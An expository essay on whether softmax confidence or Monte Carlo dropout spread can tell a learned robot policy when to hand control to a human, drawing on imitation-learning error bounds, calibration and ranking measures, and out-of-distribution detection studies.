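# Softmax outputs and Monte Carlo dropout as confidence signals for robot-to-human handover

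## Learned robot policies and what a confidence score must do

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot observes to its next action. In most current work, this function is a neural network that engineers train on recorded data instead of writing by hand. Trained networks sometimes fail in situations nobody foresaw, so some designers keep a person on standby. The robot works alone until its software requests help, and then the person takes control in what is called a handover. The handover depends on a number, available while the robot is working, that distinguishes when the policy will succeed from when it will fail.

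*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot had to pull a piece of chicken or bovine tissue into a target shape. A depth camera recorded the current shape, five separately trained copies of a network called DeformerNet each proposed a gripper movement, and the robot carried out the average. The software also measured how far apart the five proposals were. In successful runs, this disagreement tended to drop sharply at the first step. When it dropped by less than a preset amount, a human operator took over and finished the task by remote control. Over 40 trials, DeformerNet missed the target shape 21 times without help, while the robot and human together missed it twice.

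Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Two other confidence signals require only one trained network. The softmax output is the probability that many networks already assign to each option they choose among. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the same network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the results disagree. The question is whether either signal is good enough for deciding when a robot should call a human.

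### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it copy an expert. A person performs the task many times while software logs each observation and the action the person chose, and a network then learns to predict the action from the observation. Researchers call this behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues first trained a driving policy this way. The network learned from 10,000 logged examples to predict a steering angle and a speed from the car's speed, heading, position in the lane and distance to the nearest obstacles.

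Training of this kind minimizes the policy's average error over the states the expert visited. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs a network receives in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect its next inputs. Suppose the cloned driver steers a little too far right. The car is now closer to the verge than the expert ever let it get, so the training data contain no examples from there, and the next steering angle is close to a guess. A second error takes the car farther out.

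*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the expected number of mistakes made by a policy trained to imitate an expert. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in a state drawn from the expert's own runs, and T the number of steps in the task. The chance of making at least one mistake is then at most about Tε, and after the first mistake all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may go wrong too. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 for a network that met only the expert's states.

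Later work shows that whether this bound can be improved depends on the assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. Intuitively, this is because the learner cannot recover after a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtained a better bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by assuming that the family of policies being trained contains the expert's, that the same parameters are used at every time step, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall against the expert then grows only linearly with the length of the task, and it need not grow at all if the total reward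 stays on a fixed scale. In their experiments, the shortfall did not depend on task length for a simulated walking robot, and performance in an Atari game improved slightly with length.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, errors can compound exponentially with task length, even in seemingly benign control systems, whereas for discrete tokens the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also finds that even plain behavior cloning can avoid this problem if the expert data are spread widely enough over the state space.

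In all these results, the training error measures agreement with the expert only in states the expert visited, which matters more for a handover rule than the exact rate. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that training can certify a match only around the expert's own trajectories. Bounds that assume one fixed environment also do not cover a robot that someone moves to a different one. Thompson's surgical robot shows how steeply performance can drop. DeformerNet learned without a demonstrator, from simulated pulls on a box-shaped object, but its training data were also fixed in advance. It succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with good grasping points and simple target shapes, but in only 1 of 15 with poor grasping points, targets that needed several different movements in sequence, or unfamiliar tissue geometry. A situation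 unlike those in the training data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) state, and a robot can enter one through its own error or because its surroundings have changed.

One remedy is to change the training. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the half-trained policy runs, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. The number of mistakes then grows linearly with the length of the task, provided that an expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. DAgger requires an expert throughout training and lets an unreliable policy control the robot, which Thompson and colleagues rule out for surgery. Kelly and colleagues made the procedure safer by letting a human driver watch and take the wheel whenever the driver judged that the car had entered an unsafe region. This is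 also a handover, but the human starts it, so someone must watch constantly and guess what the robot will do next. If the robot requests the handover instead, nobody has to watch constantly, but detecting trouble depends entirely on a computed score.

### A score and a threshold

In the simplest handover rule, software computes an uncertainty score from the current observation, and the robot requests a human when the score exceeds a threshold. If the software computes a confidence score instead, the robot requests a human when the score falls below the threshold. Thompson and colleagues set their threshold from 30 earlier trials. Kelly and colleagues derived theirs from drivers' interventions. Each time a driver took the wheel, they logged the policy's "doubt", a measure of disagreement within an ensemble of networks, and they averaged the last quarter of the log to get the threshold. They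 used it to map where the finished policy was risky, and left its use as a handover trigger for later work.

The score can come from outside the policy. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed rules on the robot's motion as common in practice. Its baseline for a tunnel-exploring robot raises an alert when the robot moves less than 4 centimeters for more than 12 seconds, or when the explored area stops growing for 10 seconds. Such rules are easy to understand, but they detect trouble only after it has started. A robot stuck in a tunnel can often wait for help, but a robot that has torn a piece of tissue has already done the harm that a handover should prevent. A score drawn from the network itself is attractive because it might rise before any harm is visible.

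A robot can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to call a human: a false alarm, where it calls although the policy would have succeeded, and a missed failure, where it does not call and the policy fails. Jiang and colleagues note that frequent requests load the operator and make the team less efficient, and that late requests can leave a failure impossible to repair. Thompson and colleagues add that a false alarm can cause a failure elsewhere by drawing a surgeon away from another patient. How to weigh these consequences against each other is a separate problem from whether the score carries any information.

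Of the 40 surgical trials, 21 needed a human and 19 did not. A threshold on the networks' disagreement about position missed 2 of the 21 failures and caused 4 false alarms in the 19 good runs. Adding a second threshold, on disagreement about rotation, reduced the missed failures to 1 but increased the false alarms to 9. Shifting the threshold on a given score likewise reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

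False alarms are hard to count because once the human takes over, nobody can see whether the robot would have succeeded alone. To measure the true rate, an experimenter must let the robot finish some runs in which it requested help, which is easy in simulation but hard to justify on a patient.

### Softmax output and dropout spread

A network that chooses among a fixed set of options first computes one unbounded number for each option, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

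pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of option k, pₖ is its softmax output, and the sum runs over all the options. If a driving network has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "straight" and "right", the outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest output, here 0.67, serves as the confidence score. It requires no extra computation because the network already calculates it to choose an action. Handing over control when this score is low is also a familiar idea in other fields. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

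Robots complicate this because an action usually has several parts and the outcome that matters lies many actions ahead. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) addresses both problems. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Some of these models pick one discrete token for each dimension of the movement, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and use the average to estimate the chance that the whole trial will succeed. They acknowledge that training fits the token probabilities to the next action, so whether the probabilities also track the outcome of the trial has to be measured.

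Other policies have no softmax output over actions. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAConf* that mainstream VLA models now use flow matching, which generates a continuous trajectory directly and has no natural token probabilities.

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example, which keeps the units from depending too closely on one another. After training, every unit is normally on, so the same input always produces the same output. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps the random switching during use. It passes one observation through the network many times, with different units off each time, and records how much the outputs vary. This variation is called the spread. Thompson and colleagues, who tried MC dropout alongside their ensemble, drew 100 outputs per observation. The spread can be calculated for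 both continuous and discrete actions, and it needs no second network. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) made the case for reading the spread as uncertainty by deriving MC dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference over the network's weights.

A deep ensemble, the method used for the surgical robot, consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The disagreement between the networks serves as the uncertainty estimate. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging methods that need less computation, and say they usually have five networks.

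Uncertainty comes in two kinds, and a handover rule should treat them differently. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and the demonstrators passed it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A network trained on their driving should output about 0.5 for each side, however many demonstrations are in the training set. Both actions are fine, so a call for help would be a false alarm. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so collecting more would reduce it. A surgical policy has this kind of uncertainty when tissue is folded into a shape absent from its training set, and calling a human is then likely to be worthwhile.

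Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split between ambiguity and unfamiliarity is a modeling convention and depends on more than the data. If the driving network also received the driver's identity, and each driver favored one side, more data could resolve the ambiguity at the obstacle. They also note that a prediction's entropy, which measures its overall uncertainty, is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. A robot that called a human whenever entropy was high would therefore call at every fork in the road, as well as in unfamiliar situations.

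### Calibration and ranking

Researchers judge confidence scores by two standards that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the example that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Zollo and Zemel apply the idea to whole robot trials, where 80 percent of the trials that start with 80 percent confidence should succeed.

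The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n trials into bins Bₘ by their confidence, takes the gap between the success rate and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of trials in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A value of 0 is perfect on this measure, but it does not show whether the score distinguishes trials that will succeed from trials that will fail. That requires a measure of ranking, most commonly the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

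An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A policy runs 100 trials and succeeds in 90. Score A is 0.90 on every trial. Score B is 0.99 on every success and 0.98 on every failure. The table includes the Brier score, another standard measure, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A lower Brier score is better.

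| | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.107 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Missed failures and false alarms | 10 and 0, or 0 and 90 | 0 and 0, with a threshold of 0.985 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating because it is 0.90 on every trial. With a threshold above 0.90, the robot calls the human on all 100 trials, and with a threshold below 0.90 it never does. Score B is badly calibrated, since it gives a 98 percent chance of success to trials that all fail, but a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 separates those failures perfectly from the successes. The Brier score slightly favors A, although it is supposed to reward informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. B's ECE of 0.107 depends on bins narrow enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 trials fall into the top bin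 and the ECE is 0.089.

Score B is easy to repair given some trials with known outcomes. One can fit an increasing curve that maps 0.99 close to 1 and 0.98 close to 0, and the AUROC stays at 1 because the curve preserves the order of the trials. Platt scaling, a standard method of this kind, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Score A cannot be repaired this way, because it gives every trial the same value and any curve would map that value to another single value. For a handover, good ranking is therefore harder to obtain than good calibration.

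Huang and colleagues first learn a raw score for how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations, then fit a Platt curve on labeled successes and failures. They also check that the result separates good runs from bad ones and doesn't just reproduce the average success rate, as score A does. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same defect when they write that a method may be "well calibrated yet uninformative".

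Calibration is still useful for setting the handover threshold. If confidence is calibrated, an average of three in ten runs scored at 0.7 will fail. The operator can use that failure rate to choose a sensible threshold, given how serious a missed failure is compared with an unnecessary handover. If the score only ranks runs by their chance of success, the operator has to find the threshold by trial and error, and may have to do so again for a new task.

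The AUROC can mislead too. It averages over all possible thresholds, while a deployed robot uses one. It also depends on which cases the score is used to separate. Many published values are for OOD detection, which means telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A score could reach an AUROC of 1 on that task and still be poor at telling successes from failures.

### Five premises

The case for using dropout spread in place of the softmax output as a handover signal rests on five claims:

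1. Softmax output is not model confidence.
2. The spread of repeated dropout runs supplies what the softmax output lacks.
3. The spread rises in OOD states.
4. High spread means that the policy is likely to fail the task.
5. A threshold on the spread yields safe handovers at a rate of alarms that people can bear.

The first three premises come from Gal and Ghahramani. They wrote that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence", argued that dropout recovers information which ordinary use of the network discards, and illustrated the gain with inputs far from the training data. They also suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human. One of their examples was a post office that sorts letters by zip code, where a clerk can read a doubtful envelope without affecting the next one. A robot's actions, however, affect the situations it faces later. An uncertain action may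 do no harm because the next one corrects it, and a confident action may be the first step of a failure. Robotics therefore has to add the fourth and fifth premises before the argument applies to robot-to-human handover.

It is reasonable to expect a policy to fail more often in unfamiliar situations, but there are exceptions. Kelly and colleagues give two reasons to expect poor performance where training data are thin: the policy has had little practice there, and experts tend to avoid dangerous regions, so the gaps in the data are more dangerous than average. The method of Huang and colleagues relies on a related assumption, that at the same phase of a task, a state better covered by successful demonstrations has at least as high a chance of success. However, a new tablecloth makes every camera image unfamiliar and may leave the grasp unaffected, while a cup can slip slowly out of a grip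 that looks the same as many successful ones. Even a confidence score that tracked unfamiliarity perfectly would raise false alarms over the tablecloth and miss the slipping cup.

A confidence score can fail the fifth requirement while meeting all the others. Thompson and colleagues applied the position threshold from their one-armed task unchanged to a two-armed one. In ten trials the robot requested help seven times, and only one request was necessary. No failure went undetected, but few surgeons would tolerate so many unnecessary requests for long.

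The first premise, that a softmax output of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right, is a weaker objection to softmax than it looks because it concerns calibration, not ranking. Failures may still tend to get lower softmax outputs than successes, and score B shows that a number can be wrong as a probability and still identify every failure. A designer could therefore accept the premise and still use softmax outputs to call for help, as long as the ranking is reliable in the states where the robot fails.

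## Why a high softmax output need not mean confidence

Gal and Ghahramani argue against treating softmax outputs as confidence by showing what can happen when a network extrapolates. In their example, a network sorts inputs into two classes, and its training inputs all lie in the middle of a horizontal axis. The network's logit is a curve fitted to those inputs. Outside their range, no data constrain the curve, so it continues in the direction it had at the edge. A point far to one side then gets a very large logit, which softmax converts into a probability of 1, although the network never trained on anything similar.

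Gal and Ghahramani argue that a softmax output can be high even when the model is uncertain because training returns a single curve, a point estimate, when many other curves would fit the same data about as well. These curves are close together near the data and spread apart farther from it. They propose passing all of these curves through the softmax function and averaging the results.

### A worked example

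Suppose a classifier with two classes is trained on inputs x between −1 and 1, and its logits are 2x for class 1 and 0 for class 2. The softmax output for class 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). This is 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and 0.99995 at x = 5. The odds in favor of class 1 rise from about 7 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1 only because the logit keeps growing linearly where there is no training data.

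Now suppose the data leave the slope uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The logit at x then has mean 2x and standard deviation x. The average output over all slopes has no simple exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard shortcut called the probit approximation. If the logit has mean m and variance v, the average output is roughly

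1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

The uncertainty shrinks the logit before the usual conversion into a probability. The last column below gives the average calculated without the approximation.

| Input | Single slope of 2 | Average over slopes, probit approximation | Average over slopes, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| x = 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| x very large | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

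The average levels off because the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio stays fixed. When x is very large, each slope gives an output of almost exactly 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The average therefore approaches the probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.98.

So averaging caps the confidence but does not return it to 0.5, the value that would express ignorance about which of the two classes is correct. A worse problem for a handover rule is that averaging lowers the values without changing their order, so the confidence is still higher at x = 5 than at x = 1. A robot that called a human whenever the averaged confidence fell below 0.9 would call at the edge of its training data but not far outside it.

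Confidence falls toward 0.5 only if the uncertainty about the logit grows faster than the logit itself. This is impossible with a single slope, but it can happen in a network with many features because an unfamiliar input may activate features whose weights the training data barely constrained.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence is capped for a broad class of two-class networks if the weights, or even just those in the last layer, follow a Gaussian distribution. They also fed random noise, magnified 100 times, to networks trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. An ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.99 on the noise and 0.96 on real test photographs. Its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.11, far worse than guessing, because the noise usually got the higher confidence. Averaging over last-layer weights lowered average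 confidence to 0.51 on noise and 0.76 on photographs, and raised the AUROC to 0.995. The test was favorable because they had chosen the width of the weight distribution partly to produce low confidence on noise. The proof does not cover Monte Carlo dropout, because switching units off at random does not produce a Gaussian distribution of weights.

### Scaling an input until the network is certain

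Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the effect in the one-dimensional sketch also occurs in a large family of real networks. Their theorem applies to classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, with the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. For almost any input x, the softmax output of one class at αx approaches 1 as the number α grows.

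The proof relies on the fact that these networks are piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and for a given on-off pattern the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Multiplying x by a growing α moves the input outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one can never re-enter it, and since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region. There the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Its softmax output is

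1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−[α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ]))

with the sum running over the other classes. Every bracket grows in proportion to α, so every exponential shrinks to 0 and the output approaches 1. The argument fails only if two classes have identical weights v in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

They also prove a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits approach 0, so the same softmax function gives every class nearly equal probability. The overconfidence therefore comes from logits that keep growing linearly rather than from softmax itself.

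The theorem doesn't apply to camera images, because pixel brightness is bounded and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. It also doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of most VLA models, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so are not piecewise linear. It is more relevant to policies that receive a few physical measurements, such as speed and distance to an obstacle, which can go well beyond the range in the demonstrations.

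A network can still be highly confident about a meaningless image when its inputs are bounded. Hein and colleagues magnified random noise until a network gave one class a probability of 99.9 percent. The median magnification factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images still got a confidence above 0.95. But a robot's camera is unlikely to record magnified noise, and the experiment does not show how often the unfamiliar scenes a robot meets also produce high confidence.

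### Overconfidence on familiar inputs

Softmax confidence can also be too high on inputs that resemble the training data. Guo and colleagues measured calibration on held-out images from the same datasets used to train the networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5 percent, and its confidence was mostly too high. An older five-layer design had an error of 4.9 percent on the same images.

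They trace the problem to the training loss. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the logarithmic loss by pushing its outputs closer to 1. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the logarithmic loss on them rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number T before applying softmax:

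confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An engineer chooses the T that minimizes the logarithmic loss on labeled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 brings the outputs closer together. With two classes and T = 2, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. Choosing T this way cut the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective calibration method that works on an already trained network.

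With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which inputs trigger a handover if the designer adjusts the threshold to match. Confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T keeps the inputs in the same order. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and with T = 2, a threshold of 0.75 selects the same cases that 0.90 selected before scaling. When Kristiadi and colleagues tried temperature scaling on their magnified noise, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC was 0.11 both with and without it.

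With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second looks safer. At T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58, and the first looks safer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions. This refers to the order of the classes for one input, which guarantees that accuracy stays the same. A handover rule compares different inputs, and temperature scaling may not preserve their order.

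Good calibration on familiar inputs does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose the temperature T come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive. Hein and colleagues add that their theorem holds for any fixed T, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after division by T.

### Softmax as a detector of unfamiliar images

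Softmax outputs can help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones even when they are too high to be read as confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this by using the largest softmax output for each input as its score. Random noise fed to a digit classifier got an average score of 0.91, which makes no sense as a measure of confidence. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because the real digits usually scored even higher. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of unrelated scenes, the average score was 0.72 and the AUROC was 0.95.

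The same score also separated wrong answers from right ones on familiar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.97 on digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, even though the wrong answers on digits had an average output of 0.86. As with score B, the values were poor probabilities but their order was largely correct.

The softmax score was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then gave it other kinds of writing. The AUROC for detecting words from tweets was 0.80, but it was 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The average softmax output on the weblogs was 0.93. A robot policy that drifts off course passes through slightly unfamiliar states before very unfamiliar ones, so an early warning would have to come while the states are still only slightly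 unfamiliar.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as a general-purpose baseline that is still "nontrivial to surpass".

### Why the score works

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu tried to explain why softmax confidence is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs when it supposedly cannot do so. They collected published results in which softmax reached an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.99 on image OOD tests. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Exceptions included a test with deliberately ambiguous training images, where one such method reached 0.998 and softmax 0.84.

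Their explanation starts with the activations of the last hidden layer, a list of numbers z that represents the features of the input. Each class i has a list of weights wᵢ, and its logit is the length of wᵢ times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. A high softmax output requires z to be long and to point clearly toward the weights of one class.

One mechanism is the arrangement of the boundaries between classes. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the training loss is lowest when the classes' weight vectors are equally long and spread as evenly as possible, and each class's examples cluster tightly along its vector. For three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks came reasonably close to this pattern, which leaves wide areas between the clusters where the softmax output is low and unfamiliar inputs can land.

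To check that the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters, they trained a small network on three classes of digits several times, freezing those weights in a different pattern each time. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5 percent with every pattern, but only the even arrangement and the freely trained weights gave a high AUROC when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing. A designer therefore cannot tell from ordinary test accuracy whether the softmax output will be useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

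The other mechanism is that a deep network filters its input for features that help with its training task. A filter that responds to the loop of a 6 or an 8 responds only weakly to a picture of a shirt. Unfamiliar inputs therefore tend to produce weaker features, or familiar features in unusual combinations. Weaker features make z shorter, which shrinks every logit and lowers the confidence as a higher temperature would. An unusual combination makes z point between the class directions, which also lowers the confidence when those directions are evenly arranged.

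Pearce and colleagues condense this into an approximate formula. With K classes, feature strength s and largest cosine c, the confidence behaves like

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

The formula is meant to rank inputs, so its values are only illustrative. With ten classes, features of strength 10 that align perfectly with a class (c = 1) give 0.9999. Halving both the strength and the cosine lowers the value to 0.70.

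They also tested the filtering more directly. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, gave it more than 100 million random patterns, and looked at those with the highest confidence. These were noisy, but all contained shapes that resembled the digits.

On this account, one-dimensional sketches mislead because a network with only one input number cannot filter. The easiest way to make that number unfamiliar is to increase it, which also increases the logit. Unfamiliar photographs, by contrast, differ in content while their pixel values stay within the usual range.

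### Where it fails

Pearce and colleagues then asked what causes the remaining failures. They trained a network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the softmax output separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 0.884, slightly better than the largest output did. They also used the same final features to measure how densely the training examples were packed around each input. This density score is low for features far from the training examples, even if they lie in the direction of one class, and it reached an AUROC of 0.926.

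They attribute the difference of 0.042 to extrapolation and to ambiguity among the training classes, and the remaining 0.074 to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce nearly the same final features. No score calculated from those features alone can distinguish such inputs.

These averages combine datasets with different results. Overlap did far more harm than extrapolation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of photographed house numbers, but extrapolation did more harm on the two simplest collections, digits and clothing. The figure for overlap also depends on the density score being close to ideal, since any shortfall in that score counts as overlap. Even so, the results weigh against the original argument that extrapolation is the main defect.

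Pretraining seems to reduce overlap. When Pearce and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a large general image collection, softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.995. The new collections included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart, so this figure is weak evidence of how well softmax entropy would work for a kitchen robot in a slightly different kitchen.

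Ambiguous training data are a harder problem for the defense of softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues argued in the same year that softmax entropy cannot reveal epistemic uncertainty, using a training set with many digits halfway between two classes. A network should give such digits a low softmax output, so a low output no longer distinguishes an unfamiliar input. Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax mixes epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty from ambiguous data, and they restrict their claim to training data with little ambiguity. They suggest using accuracy to check for ambiguity, since a network cannot be highly accurate on conflicting labels. Robot demonstrations often fail this check because people do the same task in different ways.

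*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) further supports the filtering mechanism. Across eight image and text datasets, the researchers found that outputs drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. They traced the drift to features that shrink, so the network's fixed internal offsets determine the output. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers but failed for some inputs, including images altered to fool the network.

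For a classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data. If ten classes are equally common, every output drifts toward 0.1 and confidence falls, as it should. Robot demonstrations are rarely so balanced. If a driver went straight in 90 percent of the logged moments, the output for "straight" drifts toward 0.9 in an unfamiliar place. A handover rule with a threshold of 0.8 would then hand control to the human at an ordinary fork, where the output is 0.5 for each side, but keep the robot driving in the unfamiliar place.

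### Which version of the premise survives

The claim that softmax output is not model confidence can mean several things, and the evidence supports some of them better than others. It is correct if it means that softmax outputs are poorly calibrated. They are often too high even on familiar inputs, and recalibrating the network on familiar inputs does nothing to prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

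In image classifiers, softmax outputs carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. An AUROC of 0.9 on noise or unrelated photographs is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the two mechanisms plausibly explain this result.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the softmax output will fall when an input is unfamiliar. Whether it does depends on the architecture, the balance and ambiguity of the training data, and how the new inputs differ from the old ones. This justifies testing softmax before anyone relies on it, but not replacing it with dropout. Replacing it would require evidence that dropout ranks the relevant inputs better. That can't be assumed, because in the worked example, averaging over the uncertain slope corrected the most extreme probability but still ranked the unfamiliar point as the safer one.

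The tests behind this verdict were also narrow. Pearce and colleagues say their results do not cover calibration, deliberately misleading inputs or networks that predict continuous quantities, and that softmax may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data. They took their unfamiliar inputs from unrelated image collections, but a robot more often meets a known scene with one thing wrong, such as a cup lying on its side.

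### What softmax means for a policy

In a classifier, the softmax output is at least an estimate of the probability that a label is correct, since exactly one label is. When a policy that chooses among discrete actions is trained by behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, its outputs instead estimate how often the demonstrators chose each action in similar states. An output of 0.95 for "straight" therefore means that nearly all of them went straight. Because the output only expresses a preference among actions, it can be high even when every available action leads to failure.

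A low softmax output is just as hard to interpret. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which outputs 0.5 for each when shown a picture containing both. The network may have detected both animals clearly, but softmax outputs must sum to 1, so they cannot both be high. An observer might still read the result as doubt. The same constraint applies to a policy whenever several actions are good.

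The outputs also depend on how finely the designer divides the actions. Suppose the demonstrators' steering angles in some state are spread evenly over a range of 10 degrees. If each option covers 5 degrees, the largest output is about 0.5. If each covers 1 degree, it is about 0.1. The driving is equally good in both cases, but a threshold of 0.3 would trigger a handover only in the second. This matters in practice for models that represent movements as tokens, because the number of tokens per dimension is an engineering choice.

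An ordinary softmax policy also has no option for declining to act. The robot carries out the action with the largest output, however low that output is, unless separate software intervenes. Kang and colleagues instead trained an image classifier to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so the network abstains if its predictions move close enough to these averages. As the images became less familiar, this network abstained more often, while a standard classifier almost never did. A robot could abstain by handing over to a human, but Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and other multi-step tasks to future work.

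Policies with continuous outputs have no softmax over actions. If such a policy outputs a single action and trains on squared error, it learns the average of the demonstrated actions, and its output doesn't show how much they varied. For example, if drivers passed an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, the policy learns to steer straight into it.

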